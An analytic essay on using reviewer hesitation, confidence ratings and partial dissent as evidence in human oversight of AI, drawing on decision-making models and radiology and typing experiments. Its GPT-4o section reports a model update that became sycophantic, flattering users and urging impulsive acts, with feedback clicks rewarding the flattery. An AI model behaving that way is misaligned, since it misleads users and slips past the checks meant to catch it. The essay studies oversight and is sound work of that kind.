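# Reviewer hesitation and unspoken doubt as evidence in AI oversight

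## What a reviewer's verdict leaves out

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and step in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, and notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes it compulsory for high-risk systems. Most checks end in a short recorded verdict, such as an approval, a rejection, a score, or a choice of A over B. Sometimes a reviewer senses a problem that the verdict doesn't record. This unreported doubt may still leave traces, such as a long pause, a low confidence rating, a skipped item or a lone vote against. An organisation could use these traces to choose which approved items a second person should review, but if they are unreliable, it would only be collecting noise about its staff.

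### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's postmortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts and no live users, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version while the company compared feedback and usage, and those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no pre-release test tracked sycophancy. In-house experts also spent time talking to the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some reported that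 its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The people deciding had to weigh good numbers against the testers' unease, and they went with the numbers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the trouble was obvious, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation) that night and began a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. OpenAI disclosed their unease later that week in the postmortem, where it called the launch "the wrong call".

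In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a candidate version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH. It had won its A/B test, and users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and according to three employees it opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. These accounts could both be true, since people may have discussed sycophancy in Slack without naming it in a test report. In both accounts, the doubt existed before the launch and the people who made the decision knew about it.

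OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and to block on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, build evaluations for sycophancy, and in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model early. By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was describing "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Letting a formal test stop a model is different from letting a tester's unease stop it.

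OpenAI clearly should have listened when testers felt uneasy about this update. Whether companies should do so as a general rule depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and nobody has published that number. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, so even a complete record would be short. We also don't know how often testers miss a problem. The March update that OpenAI went back to, called GG, was itself too sycophantic by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, but neither they nor OpenAI report how testers had felt about it.

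Unease about models may be common. Lambert (2025), a researcher who trains language models, remarks in the commentary *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that weird models turn up all the time and that it is hard to pin down what is off about them. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who use AI tools, and 86% had at some point encountered a model that "felt" significantly different from its benchmark scores. The survey is weak evidence that unease is common, because the respondents were volunteers from social media, the question covered their whole experience, and a model can feel better than its scores as well as worse. Still, if most testers find something odd in most models, a launch committee learns very little from hearing that one "felt off".

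### Where people review AI

Pre-release testing, as in the GPT-4o case, produces few verdicts, and each one matters a great deal (ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time). The informal part of this testing can reveal problems that scores don't capture well. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of people who build products on language models, found that qualitative checks reveal mismatches between developers' and users' expectations that binary signals miss.

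Preference labelling is at the other extreme, with huge numbers of small verdicts. It feeds reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping how a model answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the usual recipe. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally they adjust the first model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model rests on a simple assumption about choice. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

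P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option with a 2-point lead has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The only human input to that calculation is the labeller's choice of answer. A labeller who picked A at once and another who wavered for two minutes before picking A produce identical training pairs. Some projects ask labellers for more detail. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert points out that the developers reduced the answers to a binary choice before training the reward model. The chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so a labeller who notices an error in both cannot express it through the choice.

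The April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company then judged the result partly by an A/B test that counted the same kind of click, so users' quick verdicts helped approve flattery that other users' quick verdicts had helped produce. The testers' feeling was useful because it didn't come from those clicks.

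People also review AI when they approve an agent's actions. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and it may need approval before it does anything risky. The reviewer gives a verdict with one click, often in the middle of other work, and may face dozens or hundreds of such requests in a day.

### Failures that look alike in the record

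Suppose a reviewer approves an item that later turns out to be defective. The record contains the approval and the later problem, but at least three different things could have happened in between.

A reviewer who approves a faulty item may have had no doubts about it, either because it looked fine or because the reviewer lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. Such failures are common. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), when programmers handed over AI-written code that still had a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Paying attention to hesitation won't catch a defect that made nobody hesitate, but better tests or a more expert reviewer might.

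A reviewer may also have a doubt but not record it, perhaps because the form has no place for it or the worry seems too vague to bother anyone with. This is unreported doubt in the strict sense, and it is the only one of these failures that response times or confidence ratings could be expected to fix.

In the GPT-4o case, the reviewers passed on their doubts and the organisation went ahead anyway, so OpenAI would have learned nothing new from a system for detecting hesitation. Gaube and colleagues observe that to intervene, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to take it. OpenAI's testers had at least some of the understanding, but someone else had the control. The company lacked a rule, settled in advance, for how a tester's unease should affect a launch.

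Reviewers may also approve without looking, which involves no doubt because they make no judgement. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the company suspects that many people click through by reflex. Reflexive approvals tend to be fast, so a rule that tries to catch bad approvals by sending slow ones to second review would miss them.

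### Four signals around the verdict

*Response time* is the time from seeing an item to giving the verdict. Suppose a teacher who marks most essays in five minutes spends fifteen on one of them, then gives it the same B as the rest. The grade doesn't show the extra ten minutes, which might mean that the teacher suspected plagiarism and let it go, that the handwriting was bad, or that the phone rang.

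A *confidence rating*, such as "about 70% sure", is the reviewer's own estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. It is only as good as the reviewer's metacognition, or monitoring of their own thinking. A reviewer who has missed a defect entirely may be sincerely confident in the verdict.

*Abstention* is declining to judge, either by skipping an item or by choosing "not sure" if the form offers it. A witness who can't pick anyone out of an identity parade has abstained, and the police learn something that a forced guess would have hidden.

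*Partial disagreement* is dissent that stops short of rejection. On a hiring panel, it might be one vote against a candidate whom the other four members want. A single reviewer can also partially disagree, as when a driving examiner passes a learner but marks a fault for poor use of mirrors. The unease about GPT-4o is another example, since the model passed overall despite doubts about how it felt.

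Software can log response time without the reviewer's help. The form captures the other signals only if someone designed it to. An eight-point preference scale, for example, has no midpoint, so a labeller who can't tell which of two answers is better still has to favor one.

### How much a signal is worth

All of these signals also appear when nothing is wrong, so their value as evidence depends on how much more often they appear when something is. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of defective items that show a signal by the share of sound items that show it.

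Suppose that 100 of 10,000 approved items (1%) are defective, and that reviewers were slow on 60% of the defective items and 20% of the sound ones, a ratio of 3. The slow pile would hold 60 defective items and 1,980 sound ones. About 3% of the pile would be defective, and second reviewers would have to read 34 items for each defect. Now suppose a better sign appears on 60% of the defective items but only 3% of the sound ones, a ratio of 20. The pile would hold 60 defective items and 297 sound ones. About 17% of it would be defective, and second reviewers would read about six items for each defect. Both signs flag 60 defective items, so the improvement comes entirely from the better sign appearing less often on sound work.

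The same arithmetic shows why the missing number in the GPT-4o case matters. In an invented example, one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about nine in ten of the bad ones. If they also feel uneasy about half of the good ones, an update that makes them uneasy has about a 17% chance of being bad, up from 10%. If they feel uneasy about only one good update in twenty, that chance is about 67%. A company might reasonably launch in the first situation and hold back in the second, and the public record doesn't show which one OpenAI was in.

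Even a fairly high ratio can mislead, because reviewers take longer on hard items, report lower confidence in their verdicts and disagree more often, and hard items may also contain more defects. Suppose half of the 10,000 items are long and contain 90 of the defects, while the short half contains the other 10. Reviewers are slow on 80% of the long items and 20% of the short ones, whether or not an item is defective. Overall, they are then slow on 74% of defective items and about 50% of sound ones, a ratio of roughly 1.5, even though they are responding only to length.

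Each signal therefore has to add information beyond the verdict and the visible difficulty of the item. To test this, researchers have to check whether, among approved items of about the same length and kind, the ones that made reviewers hesitate turn out to be defective more often. In the invented example they do not, and word count alone would have identified the riskier half.

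## What models of decision-making say about time and confidence

An approval can carry information about a defect only if the reviewer had some evidence of the defect and approved the item anyway. Psychologists have two standard models of how this could happen. Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a faint signal from noise, covers the verdict and the reviewer's confidence in it. The drift-diffusion model adds the time the verdict takes.

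### Near misses among the approvals

In signal detection theory, a reviewer's internal evidence about an item is a single number for how suspicious the item seems. This evidence is partly random, so sound items sometimes look suspicious and defective ones sometimes look fine. The reviewer flags any item whose evidence exceeds a threshold and approves the rest.

Suppose the evidence for sound items follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence for defective items follows N(1.5,1). A reviewer who flags anything above 2 catches about 31% of the defective items and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Researchers can use these two rates to calculate d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two distributions, which measures how well the reviewer can tell defective items from sound ones. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*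 that d′ stays the same when a person becomes stricter or more lenient, so in this example it is 1.5 wherever the threshold lies.

The other 69% of the defects get through. About 55% of the missed defects had evidence between 1 and 2, just short of the threshold, compared with only 14% of the approved sound items. A near miss therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost 4, and the ratio at the threshold is about 9. If 100 of 10,000 approved items are defective, the near misses include 55 of the defects and about 1,380 sound items, so second reviewers checking the near misses would read 26 items for each defect.

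The reviewer in this example may be doing the job well. If 1% of incoming items are defective, an item with evidence of exactly 2 has only a 6% chance of being defective. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch 69% of the defects but would also flag 16% of the sound items, which few organisations would accept. The problem is that with a yes-or-no decision, an item at 1.9 gets the same approval as an item at −1.

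The ratio of 4 assumes that every defect makes some impression on the reviewer. In the study of AI-written code by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who handed over defective code were usually confident in it. If half of the defects make no impression, so that they produce the same distribution of evidence as sound items, the ratio drops to about 2.2. The calculation also assumes that somebody can observe the evidence. It exists only in the reviewer's head, so an organisation has to estimate it from signs such as response times or confidence ratings.

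### How long a decision takes

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up until there is enough for one of two answers. Ratcliff and McKoon's *The Diffusion Decision Model* (2008) describes this as a noisy path that starts at 0 and stops when it reaches one of two limits, +*b* or −*b*, one for each answer. The drift *v* is the path's average speed towards the right answer, and it is high when the item is clear. The noise makes the path wander, so it sometimes ends at the wrong limit. The distance *b* represents caution, because a reviewer with distant limits needs more evidence before answering.

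Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*bv*))

mean time = (*b* / *v*) × tanh(*bv*)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as *bv* grows, and the units of time are arbitrary. The first formula is the same curve that reward models use for preferences, with 2*bv* in place of the difference between two scores. This is why some researchers want to train reward models on response times as well as choices.

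Three invented cases show how the formulas behave.

| Case | Drift *v* | Limit *b* | Chance of being right | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, easy item | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Careful reviewer, hard item | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hurried reviewer, hard item | 0.5 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.09 |

The careful reviewer's slow answers are less reliable than their quick ones, but the hurried reviewer is by far the fastest and is right only slightly more than half the time.

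*Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reports that in laboratory experiments, wrong answers are reliably slower than right ones when decisions are difficult and people are cautious, but reliably faster when decisions are easier and people are hurrying. An organisation could account for lasting differences between reviewers by comparing each one with their own usual pace, but the same person may be careful at ten in the morning and hurried at five.

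The comparison would also have to be between items of the same kind. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) expect people to take longer to choose between two apartments than between two lunches, even when the difference in value is the same for both pairs, because people start out less sure how much apartments differ. By the same reasoning, a reviewer might take longer over a database migration than over a spelling fix without doubting either.

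Even when difficulty affects response time, most answers may take about as long on hard cases as on easy ones. Ratcliff and McKoon had 15 students watch moving dots on a screen and judge whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. As the chance of a dot joining that common movement fell from 50% to 5%, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, but the mean response time rose only from about 550 to about 660 milliseconds. The fastest answers slowed by less than 40 milliseconds and the slowest by as much as 300. Because the slowdown came mainly from occasional very slow answers, an organisation that looked only at average times would miss most of the effect.

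### What a slow approval is evidence of

For a given drift and limit, the answer and the time it takes are independent, a property that Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. When the path reaches a limit, the odds that it is the right one are e^(2*bv*) to 1, however long the path took. The careful reviewer has a 73% chance of being right about the hard item whether the answer takes 0.2 units of time or 3. A long pause is a sign that the item is hard, but if we already know how hard the item is, the pause is no evidence that the answer is wrong.

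In the model, if a sound item and a defective item are equally hard to judge, the evidence drifts towards "approve" for the first as fast as it drifts towards "reject" for the second. Mistaken approvals of the defective item then take exactly as long, on average, as correct approvals of the sound one. The slowness of an approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is useless for choosing items for second review.

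Response time still can't separate missed defects from correct approvals when reviewers expect to approve nearly everything. Ratcliff and McKoon explain that when one answer is usually right, people may start closer to that answer's limit. If the careful reviewer starts halfway towards "approve", the chance of missing a hard defect doubles, from 27% to 54%. Misses take 0.53 units on average and catches take 1.17, but correct approvals of equally hard sound items also take 0.53.

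Response time becomes useful for telling right answers from wrong ones when drift varies from item to item. In an illustration by Ratcliff and McKoon, people answer one group of items in 400 milliseconds on average and get 5% wrong, and answer a harder group in 600 milliseconds and get 20% wrong. Within each group, right and wrong answers take equally long. If we pool equal numbers of answers from both groups, the wrong answers average 560 milliseconds and the right ones about 490, because most of the wrong answers come from the harder group.

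If half of the careful reviewer's items are like the easy one and half are like the hard one, about 32% of wrong answers take longer than 1 unit of time, compared with 18% of right answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Within each group the ratio is 1, so a slow answer is no further evidence of error to someone who can already tell the easy items from the hard ones.

Word counts and file types won't sort items perfectly by difficulty, though, so response time may still be useful. Ratcliff and McKoon assume that drift varies even among items an experimenter treats as identical, such as words that people have studied the same number of times. Two forty-line functions written by an AI may differ greatly in how hard they are to check, and the reviewer's pace may be the only record of that difference. Sending the slow ones to second review would then pick out items that are hard to judge,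 whether or not the reviewer felt any doubt.

So far the limits have been fixed. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the limits move closer together over time, later answers to the same item are less likely to be right. If the careful reviewer's limit falls from 1 to 0.3 during a long review of the hard item, the chance of being right falls from 73% to 57%. A slow approval would then be a sign of error even among equally hard items.

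Fudenberg and colleagues derive shrinking limits from a simple problem. A person has to choose between two options without knowing how much they differ, and loses something with every minute spent looking. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably about equally good and it makes sense to stop. This reasoning works for a labeller comparing two answers, since picking the slightly worse one does little harm. It is a poor reason for approving code, because a bug can be just as serious when the evidence for it is still unclear after twenty minutes.

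People's limits may not shrink in any case. Ratcliff and colleagues describe a comparison of hundreds of participants in ten studies, in which fixed limits fitted the great majority better than shrinking ones. The support for shrinking limits came mostly from monkeys and other primates, or from people doing experiments designed for those animals. Ratcliff and colleagues add that other favourable studies mostly used unusual tasks, for example with very long decision times or slowly changing evidence. These findings count against shrinking limits as a general theory, but a long review is more like those unusual tasks than like a half-second judgement about dots.

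### How well confidence separates right from wrong

Asking reviewers to rate their confidence is a more direct way to find the near misses. This works only if reviewers are less confident when they are wrong. Fleming and Lau call the strength of this relationship metacognitive sensitivity, and they distinguish it from metacognitive bias, a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

Suppose Ana and Ben each give 100 verdicts, 80 right and 20 wrong. Ana says she is sure about 60 of her right verdicts and 5 of her wrong ones. Ben says he is sure about 76 of his right verdicts and 19 of his wrong ones. Ben is more confident, but his ratings are useless for finding mistakes because he is unsure about 5% of his right verdicts and 5% of his wrong ones. Ana is unsure about 75% of her wrong verdicts and 25% of her right ones, so her doubt has a likelihood ratio of 3. Telling Ben to be more modest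 would lower his ratings but wouldn't necessarily make them more informative.

With a finer scale, researchers can use all of the ratings by moving the cutoff for high confidence. On a four-point scale, they first count ratings of 2 or more as high, then 3 or more, then only 4. For each cutoff, they plot the share of right verdicts given with high confidence against the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence. The points trace a type 2 ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, where "type 2" means that people are judging their own answers instead of the items. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana's single split gives an area of 0.75, and Ben's gives 0.5, the value for ratings that carry no information.

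The area also depends on how good the person is at the task. Someone who is guessing can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they are right only by chance. Meta-d′ takes this into account. It is the d′ that a person with ideal self-monitoring would need to produce the observed ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.05 has an M-ratio of 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the verdict and the rating.

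Such losses make near misses harder to find. In the signal detection example, suppose the reviewer's report adds random error as large as the noise already in the evidence. Among approved items, the likelihood ratio for a report above 1 then falls from almost 4 to about 2.3.

Measuring one reviewer's sensitivity takes a lot of data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets and recommends at least 100 trials per person. Even with more trials than that, scores varied considerably from day to day. For the M-ratio, agreement between days was only 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Average confidence was much steadier, with agreement above 0.86. An organisation could therefore identify fairly easily which reviewers tend to be confident, but would struggle to measure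 how well each reviewer's confidence tracks their accuracy.

The problem is worse in review work than in the laboratory, where tasks are hard enough to produce plenty of errors. With a 1% defect rate and the 31% catch rate above, an organisation would need more than 7,000 of one reviewer's items, all with known outcomes, to observe 50 missed defects. It could plant known defects to speed this up. Comparing reviewers would still be risky, because the M-ratio also changes with how cautiously people answer. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* found this in simulations and when participants were told to favour speed or accuracy. It proposes a replacement, the v-ratio, which uses drift and doesn't depend on the limit.

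Approvals raise a further difficulty because they are "nothing there" answers. In *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, 35 people looked for a faint target and were right about 75% of the time. They gave the top confidence rating to 46% of their "yes" answers but only 26% of their "no" answers. If reviewers behave similarly, approvals will look less confident than rejections even when nothing is wrong. The ratings may still be useful, because the seven experiments in *Stage 2 Registered Report* showed no clear link between lower confidence in a kind of answer and a poorer ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The kinds of answer that people gave with less confidence were mostly slower too. An organisation should therefore compare approvals with other approvals rather than with rejections.

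People tend to be less confident when they take longer to answer, but the link can be too weak for response time to stand in for confidence. In *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, 47 people did a task where they could choose when to answer, and their confidence fell as they took longer, even after the researchers controlled for the evidence and for whether the answer was right. But *Left or right?* reports correlations of only −0.12 and −0.33 between time and confidence on individual trials in its two experiments.

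Timing the rating itself is no better. Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, found that people are quickest with whichever rating they use most often. A reviewer who almost always clicks "very sure" might pause before clicking "fairly sure" simply because they rarely use that button.

### From half-second choices to long reviews

Most of this theory comes from people making simple choices in about a second. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the drift-diffusion model to decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average and involve a single stage. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, suggest that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts at deciding. Someone reviewing a contract may settle one clause, get stuck on the next, look up a definition and start again. The total time then covers many small decisions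 and other tasks, and no single drift or limit describes it.

Reading time is another obstacle. The model's formulas cover only the time spent deciding, and researchers treat the rest, such as taking in the item and pressing a key, as a separate "non-decision time". In the laboratory, the spread in non-decision time is typically less than a quarter of the spread in decision time, but Sawarni and colleagues point out that in language tasks non-decision time may depend on the text. If a reviewer spends four minutes reading an answer and ten seconds deciding, almost all the logged time is reading, and a one-minute interruption would obscure any hesitation.

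The basic model also assumes that evidence drifts steadily, but a programmer reviewing code may read thirty harmless lines and then see one that deletes the wrong file. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the model lets evidence arrive in any way, including sudden jumps, it can fit every possible pattern of answers and response times, so it no longer predicts anything. Ratcliff and colleagues report conflicting results from experiments that present evidence piece by piece. In some, people gave more weight to later pieces, and in others they gave more weight to earlier ones. When researchers examined the full spread of response times in one such task, a model in which people count only large pieces of evidence did better than a basic model of steady accumulation.

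These objections apply most strongly to the timing model. Signal detection theory includes no assumption about how evidence builds up, and researchers have used its measures well beyond flashes and dots. *Contested science*, for example, applies meta-d′ to how well people know whether they have interpreted scientific evidence correctly. The theory still reduces a whole review to one number for suspicion, which is crude when a reviewer is sure about nine parts of an item and uneasy about the tenth.

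Fudenberg and colleagues are more hopeful about long decisions and expect the same forces to operate when people choose an apartment. Research on fingerprint examiners offers some support for this. In *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, examiners deciding whether pairs of prints matched took longer over the comparisons they rated as more difficult (a correlation of 0.71) and were less confident about the slower ones (−0.59). Their confidence also correlated with accuracy (0.52). The broad pattern therefore holds in at least one skilled job where mistakes are serious. But these figures compare averages for each pair of prints, so they mostly reflect which pairs were hard. They can't show whether an examiner who got a pair wrong had hesitated longer than colleagues who got it right, and the basic drift-diffusion model predicts no such difference between equally cautious examiners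 who find the pair equally hard.

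## Experiments on errors people notice but do not report

Researchers test whether people hesitate over their own mistakes by setting tasks with known answers and comparing how people behave when they are wrong and when they are right. They look for differences that the answers themselves don't reveal, and have found them in typists, students, radiologists and eyewitnesses. But nearly all of these results are averages over many trials, and anyone choosing items for second review has to decide about one item at a time.

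### Slowing down after a mistake

Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, had skilled typists copy words while software secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The typists mostly believed the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and often accepting blame for the inserted errors. But their typing slowed after their real mistakes, including the ones the software had hidden, and not after the inserted ones. This slowing would therefore be a better guide to what a typist had really typed than the typist's own account.

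Stafford (2014) describes an experiment in which people typed 100 sentences without seeing what they typed. Wrong keystrokes were slower than matched correct ones, and so were the keystrokes that followed them. Typing just before an error was as fast as usual, though its speed varied more. This makes it less likely that a difficult stretch of text caused both the error and the slowing.

The typing experiments are informative about slips, such as clicking "approve" a moment too soon, but much less so about mistakes of judgement. A typist who hits the wrong key knows what they meant to type, whereas a reviewer who approves a faulty contract clause usually meant to approve it.

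Slips can still cause many of the misses when people work quickly and problems are rare. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each person searched 1,400 displays at their own pace, pressing one key if a tool was present and another if it was absent. In one block of 1,000 displays, only 2% contained a tool. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing the Escape key during the next display.

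| Share of displays with a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses, correction group, before corrections | Misses, correction group, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

In the block with the rarest tools, the ten people who could correct themselves had about 200 tools to find between them. They missed roughly 54 at first and corrected 34 of those misses by pressing Escape. Across the whole experiment, 94.4% of corrections fixed a miss, so second reviewers who checked only the corrected answers would almost always have found a tool that was missed at first.

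Response times were a much worse guide to where the misses were. Among the people who couldn't correct themselves, answers just after a missed rare tool were on average 161 milliseconds slower than answers just before it, even though nobody told them they had missed anything. A log of response times would show that delay on the next item, so an organisation that sent slow approvals to second review would recheck the item after the miss instead of the one that was missed.

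Corrections helped less in later experiments. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct themselves in more demanding searches and found that they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) cite this and two further studies in which correction reduced misses but the effect of rarity remained. Being able to correct a response does not help people who stop searching before they reach the target.

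The value of an undo key depends on how quickly people work. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so hasty key presses probably don't explain many of their misses. Airport screeners spend only three to five seconds on a bag. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands with one click, dozens of times a day, works more like an airport screener, so a button for taking back the last approval might help them correct some real misses with very little extra effort.

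### Doubt about an obvious answer

Misjudgements are harder to study than slips because people often can't say what they suspected. One group of psychologists has studied them using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. If the puzzle instead says that the bat costs $1, the answer is 10 cents.

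If people who wrongly answer "10 cents" to the first version are less confident than people who correctly answer "10 cents" to the second, the first group may have sensed that something was wrong and answered anyway. A review process needs a similar comparison between approvals of defective items and approvals of sound ones.

Frey and De Neys (2017), in *Is Conflict Detection in Reasoning Domain General?*, gave 318 students five types of puzzle, each in tricky and straightforward versions, and asked for a confidence rating from 0% to 100% after every answer. About 75% of the students were less confident on the tricky versions. The average drop was 9.5%, but it ranged from 23% for puzzles like the bat and ball to almost nothing for logical syllogisms. The 75% is weaker evidence than it seems, because any drop counted, however small, and up to half of the students would show one by chance if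 ratings varied at random.

Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, argues that sensing a difference between two versions of a puzzle does not mean people realise their answer is wrong. They may be reacting to a feature unrelated to the logic. For instance, the tricky version of the bat-and-ball puzzle has a longer and more awkward sentence.

Mata also compared tricky puzzles with general-knowledge questions, where people who don't know the answer usually aren't tempted by a wrong one. In two studies, with 59 and 90 German students, people were about as confident in their wrong answers to the tricky puzzles as in their right answers to the general-knowledge questions. In two further studies, people showed some sign of doubt, as they were less confident in wrong answers to tricky problems than in right answers to straightforward ones. But in one of these studies,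 their confidence in the wrong answers still averaged 6.27 on a nine-point scale.

The largest study used 20 problems and 139 Portuguese students. On the straightforward problems, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 1.29 standard deviations. On the tricky problems, the gap was only 0.36. This weakens the case for using low confidence to find hidden defects, because confidence was least informative where the wrong answer looked right. The result is consistent with the misplaced confidence that Dissanayake and colleagues found among programmers.

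More hopefully, in earlier work that Mata reviews, people became much less confident in their wrong answers when researchers showed them the right answer as a possibility, without saying it was right. They also became less confident when asked to think of answers other people might give. Some doubt may therefore not exist until someone prompts it, in which case timing or measuring would not have found it beforehand.

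Reviewers mostly judge other people's answers rather than produce their own. In *Recognizing biased reasoning*, Janssen, Velinga and colleagues (2021) had 159 people solve problems and evaluate decisions that others had made. Confidence dropped on the tricky versions of both tasks. Response time was a less reliable signal on the new tasks, including the evaluation of others' decisions. This is one of the closest laboratory parallels to reviewing AI outputs, and it favours asking reviewers how sure they are over timing them.

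### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking can show which part of an item made a reviewer pause, which total response time can't. When a radiologist misses a lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer, researchers can check whether the radiologist looked at it and for how long.

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978), in *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-Making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, sorted missed nodules into three kinds by how long the reader looked at them. In about 30% of misses, the reader never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, the reader looked too briefly to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the reader looked at it for a long time and still didn't report it. Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Missed lung cancer from the posteroanterior chest radiograph*, likewise found that readers looked directly at most nodules and, on average, looked for a long time at those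 they missed.

A reader who looks at a spot for a long time but doesn't report it may have unreported doubt, or may have examined it carefully and confidently decided that it was a blood vessel. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on missed lung cancers, notes that researchers generally assume a longer look means less confidence. Viewing times in the chest X-ray studies it covers ranged from 0.32 to 3.80 seconds, so a cutoff that works in one study could easily fail in another.

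In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested whether these long looks could help readers find what they had missed. After trainee radiologists had searched a chest image, a computer circled every place they had looked at for more than a second in total. When the trainees viewed the image again with the circles, their performance improved by 16%, and they found more nodules without raising more false alarms. Their performance didn't change when they took a second look without circles.

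The design is strong because the comparison with a plain second look rules out extra time alone as the explanation. But the experiment used far more detailed data than most review software could collect. If the researchers had recorded only how long trainees spent on each image, they could only have told them to look again, which did not help without the circles.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* tested a different kind of gaze feedback, which showed people the parts of a display they hadn't yet inspected. The feedback was meant to keep people from missing rare targets by stopping their search too early, but it didn't help. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the circles in that experiment marked places that readers had already examined at length. A tool for recovering doubts and a tool for making people more thorough therefore need separate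 evidence.

Recent work has looked for weaker signs that people noticed an error. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tracked the eyes of six experienced radiologists while they read 18 chest CT scans, nine of which contained a total of 16 nodules. The six radiologists made about 57 misses in total, a rate of 59%. They looked at the missed nodules for 228 milliseconds on average, compared with 175 milliseconds for the same places on normal scans (*p* = 0.005). Their pupils were also about 7% larger in area (*p* = 0.04), which can be a sign of arousal.

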